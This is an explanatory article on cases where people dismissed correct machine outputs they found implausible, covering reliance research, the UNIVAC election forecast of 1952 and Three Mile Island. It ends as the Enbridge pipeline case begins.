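# When operators suppressed correct machine predictions they found implausible

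## What counts as suppressing a correct machine prediction

According to the popular account of election night 1952, the American television network CBS refused to believe a UNIVAC computer's forecast of the presidential vote, which turned out to be right. The journalism scholar Ira Chinoy calls this account "cartoon-like" in the University of Maryland's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*. People in control rooms, cockpits and government offices have since done what the account describes, ignoring, changing or withholding correct machine results that they judged impossible or nearly so.

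A case counts as suppressing a correct machine prediction if a machine's output reached a person who could act on it or pass it on, that person ignored, altered, switched off or withheld it because it seemed implausible, and the output proved correct. An output is anything a machine reports, such as a forecast, measurement, alarm, recommendation or flag. People also suppress wrong outputs, and often should, but those cases don't count here.

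Each condition can be hard to establish. A reading in a log file that nobody opened does not meet the first. Correctness is fairly easy to judge for alarms and measurements. An alarm is correct if the problem it warns of was present, and a measurement is correct if later, better measurements confirm it. Forecasts that give odds are harder to judge, because a single outcome can show that the event rated as likely happened, but not that its probability was 90%. Motive is usually the hardest condition to establish. A manager who withholds a true figure because it would embarrass the company has suppressed a correct output, but not out of disbelief. People who explain their reasons afterwards also know the outcome, which may affect their accounts.

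### The four possible outcomes

Rejecting an output is a mistake only if the output was right, so a fair account needs to cover both right and wrong outputs, whether accepted or rejected. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports some numbers for these four combinations from an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model. The researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of them. The percentages below are shares of all 3,840 decisions.

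| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance (54.2%) | Under-reliance (20.8%) |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance (15.3%) | Justified rejection (9.7%) |

Under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is correct, and over-reliance is accepting machine advice that is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse", and *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) paired that term with "disuse" for under-reliance. Over-reliance is also called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. The paper also discusses a case in which a bias against the automation caused the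 harm.

Researchers call any human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation an override. Participants in the car experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They were right 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Their overrides were still better than random, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so overriding would have improved their accuracy only if they had been more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

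Calibrated reliance means accepting machine advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. A person with good grounds for rejecting an output will sometimes reject a correct one, so one bad outcome does not prove bad calibration. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) counts blanket trust, indiscriminate rejection, and checking only for plausibility as failures of calibration. The last matters most for surprising outputs, because someone who checks only for plausibility will reject a correct result that looks strange, as well as accept a wrong one that looks ordinary.

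The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the machine's prediction. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the traditional way of scoring reliance has the same gap, so it cannot separate people who judged the advice well from people who already agreed with it. A newer method records the person's answer both before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to define "incorrect self-reliance" as keeping a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice. Suppressing a correct prediction has the same structure, but also requires that the person found the advice hard to believe.

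Recording a first answer also gives the two errors different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that they missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct help, while the AI misled them 1.7% of the times they had started out right. Those figures are far below those from the car experiment, where participants gave a single answer with the advice already on the screen. The tasks also differed, and neither pair of figures is a general rate of human disbelief.

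### False alarms, base rates and hit rates

A false alarm warns of a condition that is absent. A nuisance alarm is correct by the system's own rules but requires no action. *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit alerts, makes nearly the same distinction, but it uses "false alert" only for alerts caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor.

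A household smoke alarm set off by smoke from a frying pan has worked as designed, even though nobody needs to leave the house. If steam from a shower sets it off, the alarm is false because there is no smoke. In the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), 42% of households with smoke alarms said one had gone off in the past twelve months when there was no fire. Of these, 77% attributed it to cooking, 13% to a low battery and 6% to steam.

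The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the occasions on which the machine could report it. Only 3% of the households had an accidental fire in those twelve months. The hit rate is the share of real events that the machine reports, and it depends on which events one counts. Thirty-nine households had a fire, and the alarm alerted 21 of them, a hit rate of 54%. But most of the other 18 said that too little smoke had reached the device. Only five thought it should have sounded, and counting only those five as misses gives 21 out of 26, or 81%. The sample is tiny, but *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports a similar result from a much larger one. Among fires that were reported to fire departments and were large enough to trigger the alarms, the alarms operated in 88%.

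A smoke alarm can catch most fires even if most of its alarms are false. Out of a hundred households, about 42 heard an alarm without a fire during the year, and an alarm alerted about two to a real fire. Anyone who hears an alarm and blames the cooking will usually be right. This follows from how rare fires are (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation), so it isn't evidence that the detector is poor.

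Whether an alarm counts as correct or as a nuisance can also depend on what people do after it sounds. Ahrens cites a 2010 poll in which more than one in five respondents whose alarms had sounded said the most recent alarm warned them of something that could have become a fire. They dealt with the hazard before it became one, so these alarms would look unnecessary in a simple count of fires.

### What resembles disbelief

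People also fail to act on correct outputs for reasons other than finding them implausible, such as not noticing them. In English fire statistics for 2013 to 2018, which Ahrens summarises, smoke alarms sounded but did not raise the alarm in 11–12% of dwelling fires. In about three-fifths of those fires a person had already raised the alarm, and in a fifth nobody was close enough to hear. The occupants failed to respond in only 13% of those fires, or about 1.5% of all dwelling fires, and some of them may have been asleep or unable to move. People can also miss an alert in the same room, because heavy mental workload can produce inattentional blindness, in which they fail to perceive something in plain view.

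Suppression out of habit is harder to tell apart from suppression out of disbelief. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 alerts from a system in West African airspace that warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Experienced controllers reviewed each alert and found that 313 were false. In 229 of these, there was only one aircraft. The system had failed to match the aircraft's radar position with the position it was broadcasting, so it displayed two aircraft in the same place and warned of a conflict between them. Of 26 controllers surveyed, about 27% said they simply inhibited these alerts because they were so frequent, and the other 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it.

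A controller who looks at an alert, decides that it is another duplicate track and dismisses it has suppressed a correct output if two aircraft really were converging. Inhibiting an alert without looking is different, because the controller has formed no view about that alert. The two behaviours can overlap, since a habit of silencing alarms usually starts as a reasonable opinion about them. Disabling a device in advance, for example by taking the battery out of a smoke alarm, is also different, because it leaves no output to disbelieve.

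An operator can also believe an output completely and do nothing. The FAA guidance allows for this by sorting alerts into three levels. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a less urgent response, and an advisory requires awareness and *may* require a response later. A pilot who reads an advisory and carries on flying has not rejected it. The same is true of an official who accepts that a risk is real but thinks it is too low for the rules to call for action. The official may be badly wrong about the threshold, but making the machine more credible would not correct that mistake.

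Disbelief can often be recognised by the explanation a person gives for the output. Someone who thinks an output is wrong usually has some idea of what produced it, such as a bad sensor or a test signal, and may have mentioned this to a colleague or written it down. Inquiries look for such remarks.

### Five questions for each case

Asking the same five questions about each case makes it possible to compare examples from aviation, nuclear power and election forecasting, which have little in common on the surface.

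1. **What did the machine report?** The exact output matters, and so does who received it and when. "Possible fault" and "pressure falling" leave very different room for interpretation.
2. **What did people expect?** An output is surprising only against an expectation, which may come from training, from opinion polls or from the last hundred alarms.
3. **What innocent explanation did they choose?** This is a harmless cause, such as a sensor fault or a routine condition, that would also account for the output.
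4. **What independent check was available?** A check is independent if it would not fail for the same reason as the first source.
5. **What did the suppression cost?** The relevant figure is the difference that acting on the output would have made, which can be much smaller than the total damage and is sometimes nothing.

Even people who are trying to be careful get the fourth question wrong, because a second source can look independent when it isn't. In the West African system, another alert calculated from the same misaligned positions would not have confirmed the first, but a radio call to the pilots would have shown whether the alert was right. In the car experiment, some participants saw one verdict that the AI had reached from the photographs alone and another from the technical specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that the advice was right 75% of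 the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants who could see the verdicts agree nevertheless followed the advice more often. Similarly, in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the rate at which teams abandoned a correct answer of their own rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

### What each kind of evidence can show

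Inquiries are the best source on why operators acted as they did, because investigators can question the people involved, read the logs and work out what someone believed at a particular minute. But inquiries normally follow disasters, so they mostly cover cases that went badly, and hindsight affects how everyone involved remembers them.

Counts from working systems give rates, which accident reports cannot. The review by Diack and colleagues found that over 99% of one system's alerts were false. It cannot establish the hit rate, because a log of alerts omits any conflict that did not produce one. It also does not show how controllers responded to the two valid alerts, because the survey asked only how they usually responded to false ones.

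Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see or not see the separate verdicts. Those who saw them accepted correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Because assignment was random, the display itself is the likely cause. How far such results apply to a control room is much less certain. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Someone paid a fixed £2.50 to judge the price of a used car has little reason to find the advice implausible and loses nothing by rejecting it.

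## Election night 1952: the UNIVAC forecast that was held back

On 4 November 1952, two American television networks used computers to forecast a presidential election for the first time. CBS borrowed a UNIVAC from its manufacturer, Remington Rand, and NBC used a desk-sized Monrobot from the Monroe Calculating Machine Company. The UNIVAC, which was too large to move easily, stayed at the factory in Philadelphia. The console viewers saw in the CBS studio in New York was a prop with lights run by Christmas-tree flashers.

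Chinoy (2010), in *Battle of the Brains*, compared the participants' accounts with recordings of the broadcasts. UNIVAC did forecast a landslide for the Republican, Dwight Eisenhower, over the Democrat, Adlai Stevenson, and the forecast came close to the result. But the popular account, in which CBS refused to believe the forecast, is wrong or unproven about who held it back, when it appeared and how far ahead of the reporters it was.

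### How the forecast worked

The program compared the votes counted so far with those the same places had reported at the same stage of earlier elections. It treated the difference as a swing and applied it to states that had not started counting.

An example with three invented states shows the steps. State A has 10 electoral votes, B has 20 and C has 15. Four years ago the Republican took 45% of the vote in A, 46% in B and 42% in C, and lost all three. Tonight A has counted a tenth of its precincts, while B and C have counted none.

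1. Look up the earlier count at the same stage. Four years ago, when A had counted a tenth of its precincts, the Republican had 40% there. Later precincts were friendlier and brought the final figure up to 45%.
2. Subtract that from tonight's count. The Republican now has 47% in A, so the swing is 7 points.
3. Add the swing to A's old final result. This gives 52%, so the Republican should win A despite trailing there at the moment.
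4. Add the same swing to the states with no returns. B goes from 46% to 53%, and C from 42% to 49%.

The forecast, based on returns from a tenth of one state, is a Republican win by 30 electoral votes to 15. Halving the swing applied to the uncounted states lowers the Republican share in state B to 49.5% and changes the forecast to a Democratic win by 35 to 10, even though the counted votes are the same.

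The UNIVAC program used more than three dozen equations. Max Woodbury, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, joined the project on 7 October and finished the formulas eight days before the election. He worked with Herbert Mitchell, who ran Remington Rand's UNIVAC applications department. Their program estimated each state's expected vote from past elections and gave the live count more weight as more votes came in. In eight states where the cities and the countryside voted differently, it handled the main cities separately. It also calculated odds for its forecasts. The participants credited Sidney Alexander, an economic adviser at CBS, with the idea of applying the swing in states with returns to states without them.

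Newspapers had looked for trends in early returns since the nineteenth century. Using a formula to project those trends onto the whole country was more ambitious, and it works only if the vote in places that report early has shifted about as much since the previous election as the vote elsewhere.

### The first forecast and its disputed time

The first forecast gave Eisenhower 43 states and 438 electoral votes, and Stevenson 5 states and 93. It put the odds of an Eisenhower win at 100 to 1 or better. Some copies of the printout show "00 to 1" because the programmers had not allowed for three-digit odds. The forecast's stated basis was 3,398,745 votes, less than 6% of the eventual total.

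Eisenhower won by 442 electoral votes to 89, so the forecast was off by four electoral votes. It was much less accurate on the popular vote, predicting about 33 million to 19 million. *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* (Bochannek, 2012) gives the final count as 33.8 million to 27.3 million. The predicted lead of 14 million votes was more than double the actual lead of 6.5 million. Anyone who objected that the majority looked too large would have been right, although the forecast had the correct winner and roughly the right number of states.

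In most accounts the forecast appeared at 8:30 p.m., but in some it appeared at 9:15. Woodbury and Mitchell's report on the project survives in two nearly identical versions, one giving 8:30 and the other 9:15. The printouts don't settle the question because they have no machine-made time stamp, only "8:30 PM" in different people's handwriting.

The vote count supports the later time. CBS sent the returns to Philadelphia by teletype, and its running total was about 1.2 million at 8:30, 2.4 million at 9:00, just over 3 million shortly before 9:15 and 4.1 million by about 9:20. The team also needed time to enter the figures, and the program took five minutes to run. IEEE-USA InSight accordingly reports that Chinoy put the time closer to 9:15. However, a news agency dispatch printed the next day gave exactly 3,398,745 votes as the basis for a different forecast, the one that CBS broadcast at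 about 10:30.

### What viewers saw instead

The team in Philadelphia looked for programming errors and found none. Although their only evidence of a fault was the forecast itself, they then weakened the part of the program that applied the swing to places without returns. Arthur Draper, a Remington Rand executive, later said on air that they had asked the machine to forget much of the trend information, "assuming that that was wrong".

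| Time | Electoral votes, Eisenhower to Stevenson | States | Odds on Eisenhower | Broadcast that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 or about 9:15 | 438 to 93 | 43 to 5 | 100 to 1 or better | No |
| About 10:30 | 314 to 217 | 28 to 20 | 3 to 1 | Yes |
| About 11:30 | 270 to 261 | 24 to 24 | 8 to 7 | Yes |
| About 11:45 | 424 to 107 | 40 to 8 | 100 to 1 or better | Yes |
| Final result | 442 to 89 | 39 to 9 | | |

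Viewers learned little from the 10:30 forecast, because Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchor, had just shown Eisenhower leading in states worth 293 electoral votes. The 11:30 forecast was much worse. It made the race a toss-up and gave Stevenson more of the popular vote, while nearly every new report favoured Eisenhower. As Charles Collingwood, the correspondent assigned to the UNIVAC, read it out, someone off camera said, "Aw, come on!" About fifteen minutes later the odds were back at 100 to 1. Cronkite pointed out that his colleague Edward R. Murrow had already called the election for Eisenhower.

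It is unclear how the weakened swing led to these numbers. The participants disagree about how many times they changed the program and the order in which the forecasts went out. Bad data may also have contributed. Sig Mickelson, who ran television news at CBS, later blamed the 8-to-7 odds partly on an extra zero in Stevenson's New York total. Remington Rand discovered afterwards that it had been feeding the machine wrong Massachusetts returns all night. Shortly before 12:30 a.m., the UNIVAC still predicted that Stevenson would win Massachusetts, but a few minutes later Cronkite described the state as definitely Republican.

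Viewers learned about the first forecast at about the same time, when Collingwood asked Draper to explain the 11:30 result. Draper gave the figures for the landslide and said, "We just plain didn't believe it." He said they should have had the nerve to trust the machine: "It was right, we were wrong. Next year we'll believe it." He also said that removing the trend information could not produce a wrong answer and would only affect the odds. This claim is hard to reconcile with a forecast that had put Stevenson ahead in the popular vote.

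### Who held it back

Draper never said who "we" were, but popular accounts soon said it was CBS. Time, reporting on the midterm elections of November 1954, wrote that CBS had kept the 1952 prediction secret. Vice says Mickelson decided to throw the forecast out. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 4th* says that Cronkite and Collingwood doubted the forecast and that the polls had predicted a landslide for Stevenson.

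The polls had suggested a closer race than UNIVAC forecast. Gallup's final figures were 47% for Eisenhower, 40% for Stevenson and 13% undecided, and Gallup warned that Stevenson was gaining and might have moved ahead. Three other analysts gave Eisenhower an advantage but would not predict his victory.

The people in Philadelphia described the decision to hold back the forecast as their own. Herman Lukoff, the engineer who kept the UNIVAC running, recalled Mitchell, Woodbury, Draper and their colleague Phillip Vincent looking at the printout in disbelief and agreeing that they could not release it. In their accounts, none of them mentions telling CBS. Mickelson wrote in 1972 that the network's news executives did not know a forecast existed. In a radio script the next day, Collingwood blamed the "miserable statisticians" in charge of the machine.

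The Remington Rand team probably acted alone in holding back the forecast, but the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The broadcast is consistent with this. Collingwood asked for a forecast at about 8:25 and had none to report at 9:30, and he seemed disappointed both times. If CBS had known about a landslide forecast, it would have had good reason to use it once the returns began to agree. However, the witnesses from both companies had reputations to protect, and Chinoy found no document that settles whether CBS took part. Bochannek also leaves open which company was responsible.

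### Why the team did not believe it

The team gave several reasons for holding back the forecast, most of them sensible. Woodbury and Mitchell wrote that everyone who had programmed the job was exhausted. Each programmer had worked 90 to 120 hours in the final week, and some had slept on cots in the factory. Nobody had found time to test the whole procedure on data from earlier elections, so the program had no track record.

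Draper added that the forecast used a small fraction of the vote. It gave Eisenhower several southern states that had barely begun to report, although the South normally voted Democratic, and it made predictions for many other states that had reported nothing. He found it "beyond comprehension" that the odds could exceed 100 to 1 on such evidence.

The polls were the weakest of the reasons for holding back the forecast. Vincent said four years later that some of the team had trusted Gallup more than the UNIVAC's extrapolation. In 1948 the polls had wrongly pointed to a victory for the Republican Thomas Dewey over Harry Truman. The pollsters of 1952 remembered this and hedged so heavily that newspapers printed the same Gallup story under contradictory headlines. With 13% of voters undecided, Gallup's final figures were consistent with either a close race or a landslide.

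The program was untested and its programmers were tired, so it could well have contained a mistake. The team also expected some of the returns to be wrong and had set up checks on them. It was reasonable to hold the first forecast for a few minutes while they looked for an error. Changing the program after they had found none is much harder to defend. A forecast is useful because it can contradict what people expect, and the team removed the part of the calculation that had done so. The 11:30 forecast also damaged the UNIVAC's reputation that night more than giving no forecast would have. Eric Sevareid, one of the network's political commentators, told viewers he was delighted that "our machine competitor" had been wrong for a while.

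### What the returns already showed

Chinoy's main finding about the decision is that the team compared the forecast with their pre-election expectations, although they could have compared it with fresh returns. Draper dismissed checking the calculations by hand as impossible in the time available, but the team could have found out whether Eisenhower was doing unusually well by listening to the radio.

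- At 7:40 p.m. the *Hartford Courant* reported that Eisenhower had carried Connecticut, one of the most closely watched states.
- Soon after 8:15 Cronkite called Eisenhower's lead in South Carolina the only "really startling surprise" so far. The state was traditionally Democratic.
- By 8:30 an editor at the *Miami Herald* had told *The New York Times* that Eisenhower would take Florida.
- At 8:35 the public opinion analyst Samuel Lubell said on CBS radio that Eisenhower would "crack the South". He based this on special telephone calls.

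Lubell's prediction was directly relevant to Draper's doubt about the southern states. Because a programming error could not have produced it or any of the other reports, they were a useful independent check.

Nobody seems to have arranged such a check. CBS sent a camera crew to Philadelphia but no correspondent, and Chinoy found no clear evidence of a plan for the statisticians to discuss forecasts with the newsroom. The team had prepared for typing errors, impossible vote totals and a computer breakdown, but apparently not for a correct forecast that they would not believe.

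The same reports make the UNIVAC's forecast less impressive. If it appeared at 9:15, there were already many signs of a strong Eisenhower vote, and the commentator H. V. Kaltenborn predicted an Eisenhower win on NBC television at about 9:35. The UNIVAC's forecast was far more precise about the scale of the victory.

Holding the forecast back therefore kept some information from viewers for about two and a half hours and embarrassed Remington Rand that night, but it did not affect who became president. Vincent later thought it had even helped the company, because the human failure and Draper's confession made a better story than a successful forecast would have. Remington Rand promoted that story afterwards (Computer History Museum, *Election Night 1952*, 2024).

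### NBC's Monrobot

A Monrobot forecast aired at about 10:05 p.m., some 25 minutes before the UNIVAC's first broadcast forecast. It was based on five million votes and made Eisenhower the favourite at 6 to 5. The odds rose to 3 to 1 by midnight and to 10 to 1 after 1 a.m. Morgan Beatty, the NBC reporter who presented the machine, said its results had looked grim for Stevenson well before a Stevenson aide reached the same conclusion. NBC had not broadcast that result when it appeared, so viewers could not check his claim.

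No description of the Monrobot's method survives. A few days before the election, its engineers had to pick bits of solder out of its magnetic memory drum, and some of its functions never worked again. There is no sign that anyone at NBC found its output hard to believe. Its odds of 6 to 5 were broadly consistent with the expected close race and gave little indication of a landslide.

### Computer forecasts from 1954 to 1960

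In January 1953, Draper told a meeting of electrical engineers that his colleagues had doubted the UNIVAC on five important occasions and that it had been right every time. He ended with the slogan "Don't THINK, let UNIVAC Do It For You!" Draper worked for the company that sold the machine, and "THINK" was the motto of its rival IBM, so this was partly a sales pitch. He also left out the UNIVAC's Massachusetts forecast on election night, which had been wrong.

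CBS used a UNIVAC again for the midterm elections of 1954. Shortly after 9 p.m. it forecast Democratic majorities of 64 seats in the House of Representatives and 23 in the Senate. Time reported that these were far too large. Collingwood thought the error arose because Delaware and Connecticut, which had reported first, had voted more heavily Democratic than the country as a whole. The program had applied their swing to the rest of the country, which had been the method's weakness from the start.

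Two hours later the UNIVAC's forecast changed to a Republican win in the House. Collingwood considered altering the machine's output, remembered that the experts had been wrong in 1952, and "decided to stick with the machine". The new forecast was wrong because a teletype operator had swapped the Democratic and Republican figures.

CBS had overlearned the lesson of 1952. That year's forecast had been right despite its operators' doubts, but this was no evidence that the 1954 data were sound. When the 1954 forecast reversed within two hours, CBS had good reason to check the latest figures against the original returns, which could have revealed the swap. Like the Philadelphia team, which had changed the machine two years earlier, Collingwood treated the choice as one between trusting it and changing it, and he chose to trust it.

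The *Detroit Times* did publish a surprising and correct machine forecast that same night. It was working with a computing laboratory at Wayne University. While the Democrat Patrick McNamara was still behind in the count, the laboratory's machine forecast that he would win a Senate seat by 42,380 votes. The newspaper printed this in an extra edition before dawn, though it later said the forecast had seemed "fantastic". McNamara won by a margin within a few hundred votes of the forecast. The success was partly luck, because the data had not been fully checked for errors.

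Other organisations became more cautious after 1952. NBC used no computer in 1954, and its news director said that a good local reporter was better than any "statistician or mechanical device". Cuthbert Hurd, an IBM executive, asked Mickelson what had happened with the UNIVAC. In a February 1955 memo, he asked his colleagues whether to trust their formulas when a result is startling or change them midway, as Woodbury had. IBM joined NBC for the 1956 election, but mainly to collect and display the votes faster. According to *The New York Times*, NBC chose not to use computers to project winners.

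Woodbury worked with the UNIVAC again in 1956, when Eisenhower and Stevenson had a rematch. The machine soon gave Eisenhower odds of 100 to 1, and this time nobody withheld them. It also predicted that Stevenson would win Tennessee. Woodbury correctly thought that must be wrong, and a messenger then brought a United Press report, based on that night's count, that the state was going Republican.

All three networks used computers in 1960 for the race between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, which was far closer than either of Eisenhower's victories. The entertainment newspaper *Variety* complained that the machines were often wrong because the vote did not follow its normal patterns, and asked why the networks had used them at all.

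## Two control rooms: Three Mile Island and the Enbridge pipeline

Holding back the UNIVAC forecast delayed some election news by about two and a half hours. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, operators explained away correct readings while a reactor core overheated. Operators in the control centre of the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge did the same in 2010 while a broken pipe spilled oil. Both groups had sensible reasons for doubt at the start, but as more evidence arrived, they kept attributing it to harmless causes.

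### The accident at Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a core keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs water to carry it away. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed because the indicator sensed only whether the valve's electrical control had switched off. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before an operator closed a second valve in the same line.

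The operators' training made the leak hard to recognise. They had learned that the pressure and the indicated water level would fall together if the reactor lost coolant. This time the pressure fell and the level rose, because the coolant expanded into the tank that the level gauge measured. The operators worried about overfilling the system and cut back the emergency water supply. At 5:41 a.m. they switched off the last of the main coolant pumps, which had been vibrating, and the remaining water boiled until its level fell below the top of the fuel.

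The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later questioned the staff under oath about what they had known that day. The NRC's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces each warning sign from the instrument to the people in charge.

### What the thermocouples measured

A thermocouple is a pair of wires of different metals joined at one end. Heating the joint produces a small voltage, which a meter or computer converts into a temperature. The reactor had 52 instrument tubes in its core, and the thermocouples in them measured the temperature where the coolant left the fuel. The staff had no training, experience or procedures for using these readings in an accident.

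The plant computer could convert the voltages only up to 700°F. Above that it printed a question mark, the same symbol it printed when a sensor or its connection to the computer had failed. When a supervisor described the question marks to the NRC at 4:10 that afternoon, he mentioned only that a sensor or connection might have failed, not that the core might be very hot.

Between 8 and 9 a.m. the station manager, Gary Miller, asked for a check on the thermocouples. Ivan Porter, an instrument engineer, and four technicians went to the room where the cables came in and connected test equipment directly to the wires, which bypassed the computer's limit. Their readings ran from 80°F to 2,620°F.

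Some of the technicians concluded that the core might be uncovered. Porter went back to the control room and gave Miller five readings, the lowest below 100°F and the highest above 2,000°F. He called them unreliable and suggested that the thermocouples might have melted and formed new junctions. He did not mention the technicians' concern. The technicians took a complete set of readings after he left, but neither Miller nor the other senior staff knew about it that day.

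Other sensors had already convinced Miller that the core was hot, and he took Porter's numbers as rough confirmation. He did not accept that it was as hot as they indicated, and he saw no further use for the thermocouples. The temperature mattered because the metal tubes around the fuel start to react with water at roughly 2,200°F. According to the 1979 President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, this reaction can damage the fuel rods and produce hydrogen.

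### Reasons to doubt the sensors

Porter had reason for his doubts. The lowest readings were almost certainly wrong, since even the cooler pipes leading back to the reactor had been about 330°F earlier that morning. If some of the thermocouples had failed, others might have failed too.

Later analysis gave the doubters more support. Some accounts put the highest readings at 4,000°F, well above the range in the NRC inquiry. Snyder (1979), in *TMI Accident*, a memo to an NRC commissioner, explained that this type of thermocouple could not measure such a temperature because its wires melt slightly above 2,700°F. A technician had apparently measured about 75 millivolts and extrapolated beyond the standard tables, which stop at about 55 millivolts, or 2,500°F.

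Snyder suggested several ways a damaged thermocouple could give a falsely high reading. The melted wires might have fused at several points, each adding its own voltage. Intense radiation might have produced a voltage across a broken circuit. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had seen false high readings of these kinds in a research reactor. Heat, radiation and chemical reactions might also have changed the alloys. In a follow-up memo, *TMI Accident*, Collins (1979) noted that all the proposed causes would make the temperature look too high.

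Melting is a good reason to reject a reading of 4,000°F, but not one of 2,620°F, which is below the wires' melting point of about 2,700°F. A melted thermocouple no longer measures temperature reliably, but it is strong evidence that the core is extremely hot. Porter and Miller seem to have treated melting mainly as a reason to set the numbers aside, although it was not an innocent explanation for the high readings, as a loose connection would have been.

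### Other signs that the core was uncovered

The staff could check the thermocouples against a different type of sensor in the "hot legs", the pipes that carry coolant out of the reactor. These sensors showed more than 700°F. The staff doubted the readings at first because they were so high and outside the instruments' calibrated range, but believed them after connecting separate equipment.

The hot-leg temperatures were alarming given the pressure. Water stays liquid at 620°F only if the pressure is at least 1,787 pounds per square inch, but when the first hot leg passed 620°F, the pressure was about 700. The pipe therefore contained steam well above the boiling point at that pressure, and the extra heat probably came from fuel that no longer had water around it. The NRC investigators doubted that the staff, given their training, should have worked out how badly the core was damaged. But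 they thought such obviously overheated steam should have led the staff to re-examine their other readings.

Another clue was a coolant pump restarted at 8:09 a.m., which drew little current and moved no water because it was spinning in steam. John Flint, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, concluded from neutron detectors and other instruments that the core had been uncovered earlier that morning. He recalled telling three people. By the time one of them, George Kunder, heard the explanation in the late morning or early afternoon, the neutron count had settled and he no longer considered it a priority. Miller did not recall hearing the explanation.

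At 1:50 p.m. hydrogen from the overheated fuel burned inside the containment building, and the pressure there jumped from about 3 to 28 pounds per square inch before quickly falling again. The jump started the building's emergency sprays, which were controlled by two separate groups of three pressure switches. A group acted only if at least two of its switches tripped, so one faulty switch could not have started the sprays. Most of the control room staff nevertheless blamed an electrical or instrument fault. Miller heard a thud, asked about it, and accepted the answer that the ventilation system had changed modes.

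Two shift supervisors later testified that they had thought the pressure jump was real, but the NRC concluded that they had not discussed this with their superiors that day. Miller learned early on 30 March that the jump was real. The plant's safety analysis had predicted that hydrogen would take months to reach a flammable level after an accident, so the investigators did not expect operators to think of hydrogen after ten hours, but they did expect operators to recognise that the pressure rise was real.

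The consequences of rejecting the thermocouple readings are hard to determine. The core had been without pumped cooling for more than two hours when the technicians took them, so accepting them could not have prevented the overheating they recorded. It might have changed later decisions. Miller had emergency cooling water turned back on at less than the maximum rate, and at 11:30 a.m. an operator reopened the relief valve to lower the pressure, which released more coolant. The plant's owner also did not tell Pennsylvania officials that it was uncertain whether the core was being cooled adequately. The NRC found that no one had intentionally withheld information, and blamed poor communication and the staff's failure to understand what was happening in the plant.

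### How a pipeline leak detector works

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and staff in Edmonton, Alberta, operated it remotely. The pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), describes several ways of finding leaks, including aerial patrols and an emergency telephone line. The most important in this case was software called the Material Balance System.

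The software contained a model of the pipe, including its length, diameter, elevation and pumps. It took live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density, calculated how much oil should be passing each flow meter, and compared that with the meter readings. If too much oil was missing from a section, it raised an alarm.

The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012) gives the thresholds in cubic metres. The alarm sounded if about 13,000 US gallons went missing in 5 minutes, 26,000 in 20 minutes or 79,000 in two hours. These are losses of about 160,000, 79,000 and 40,000 gallons an hour, so a five-minute alarm indicated the fastest leak.

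The calculation assumed that liquid filled the pipe, which is not always true. If the pressure at some point falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour, and a bubble divides the liquid into two columns. Operators call this column separation. It is most common on high ground, and can follow a shutdown in which oil drains to lower parts of the line. When pumping resumes, the oil has to fill the gap. Until it does, more oil goes in than comes out, and the pressure beyond the gap stays low.

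A leak produces the same readings as column separation. Operators usually fix column separation by pumping in more oil, which makes a leak worse. A rupture can also cause column separation, because the escaping oil leaves a gap. The software may therefore have been right to show column separation near Marshall, but this was not evidence that the pipe was intact.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its control room attributed signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company then adopted a "10-minute rule", which required operators to shut the line down if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes, and to keep it shut until they had resolved the problem.

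### The first alarms

Line 6B ruptured at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 25 July 2010, while the operator was stopping the pumps for a planned ten-hour shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and the Marshall pumping station, 0.6 miles upstream of the break, shut down automatically. At 6:03 p.m. the operator received a five-minute leak alarm.

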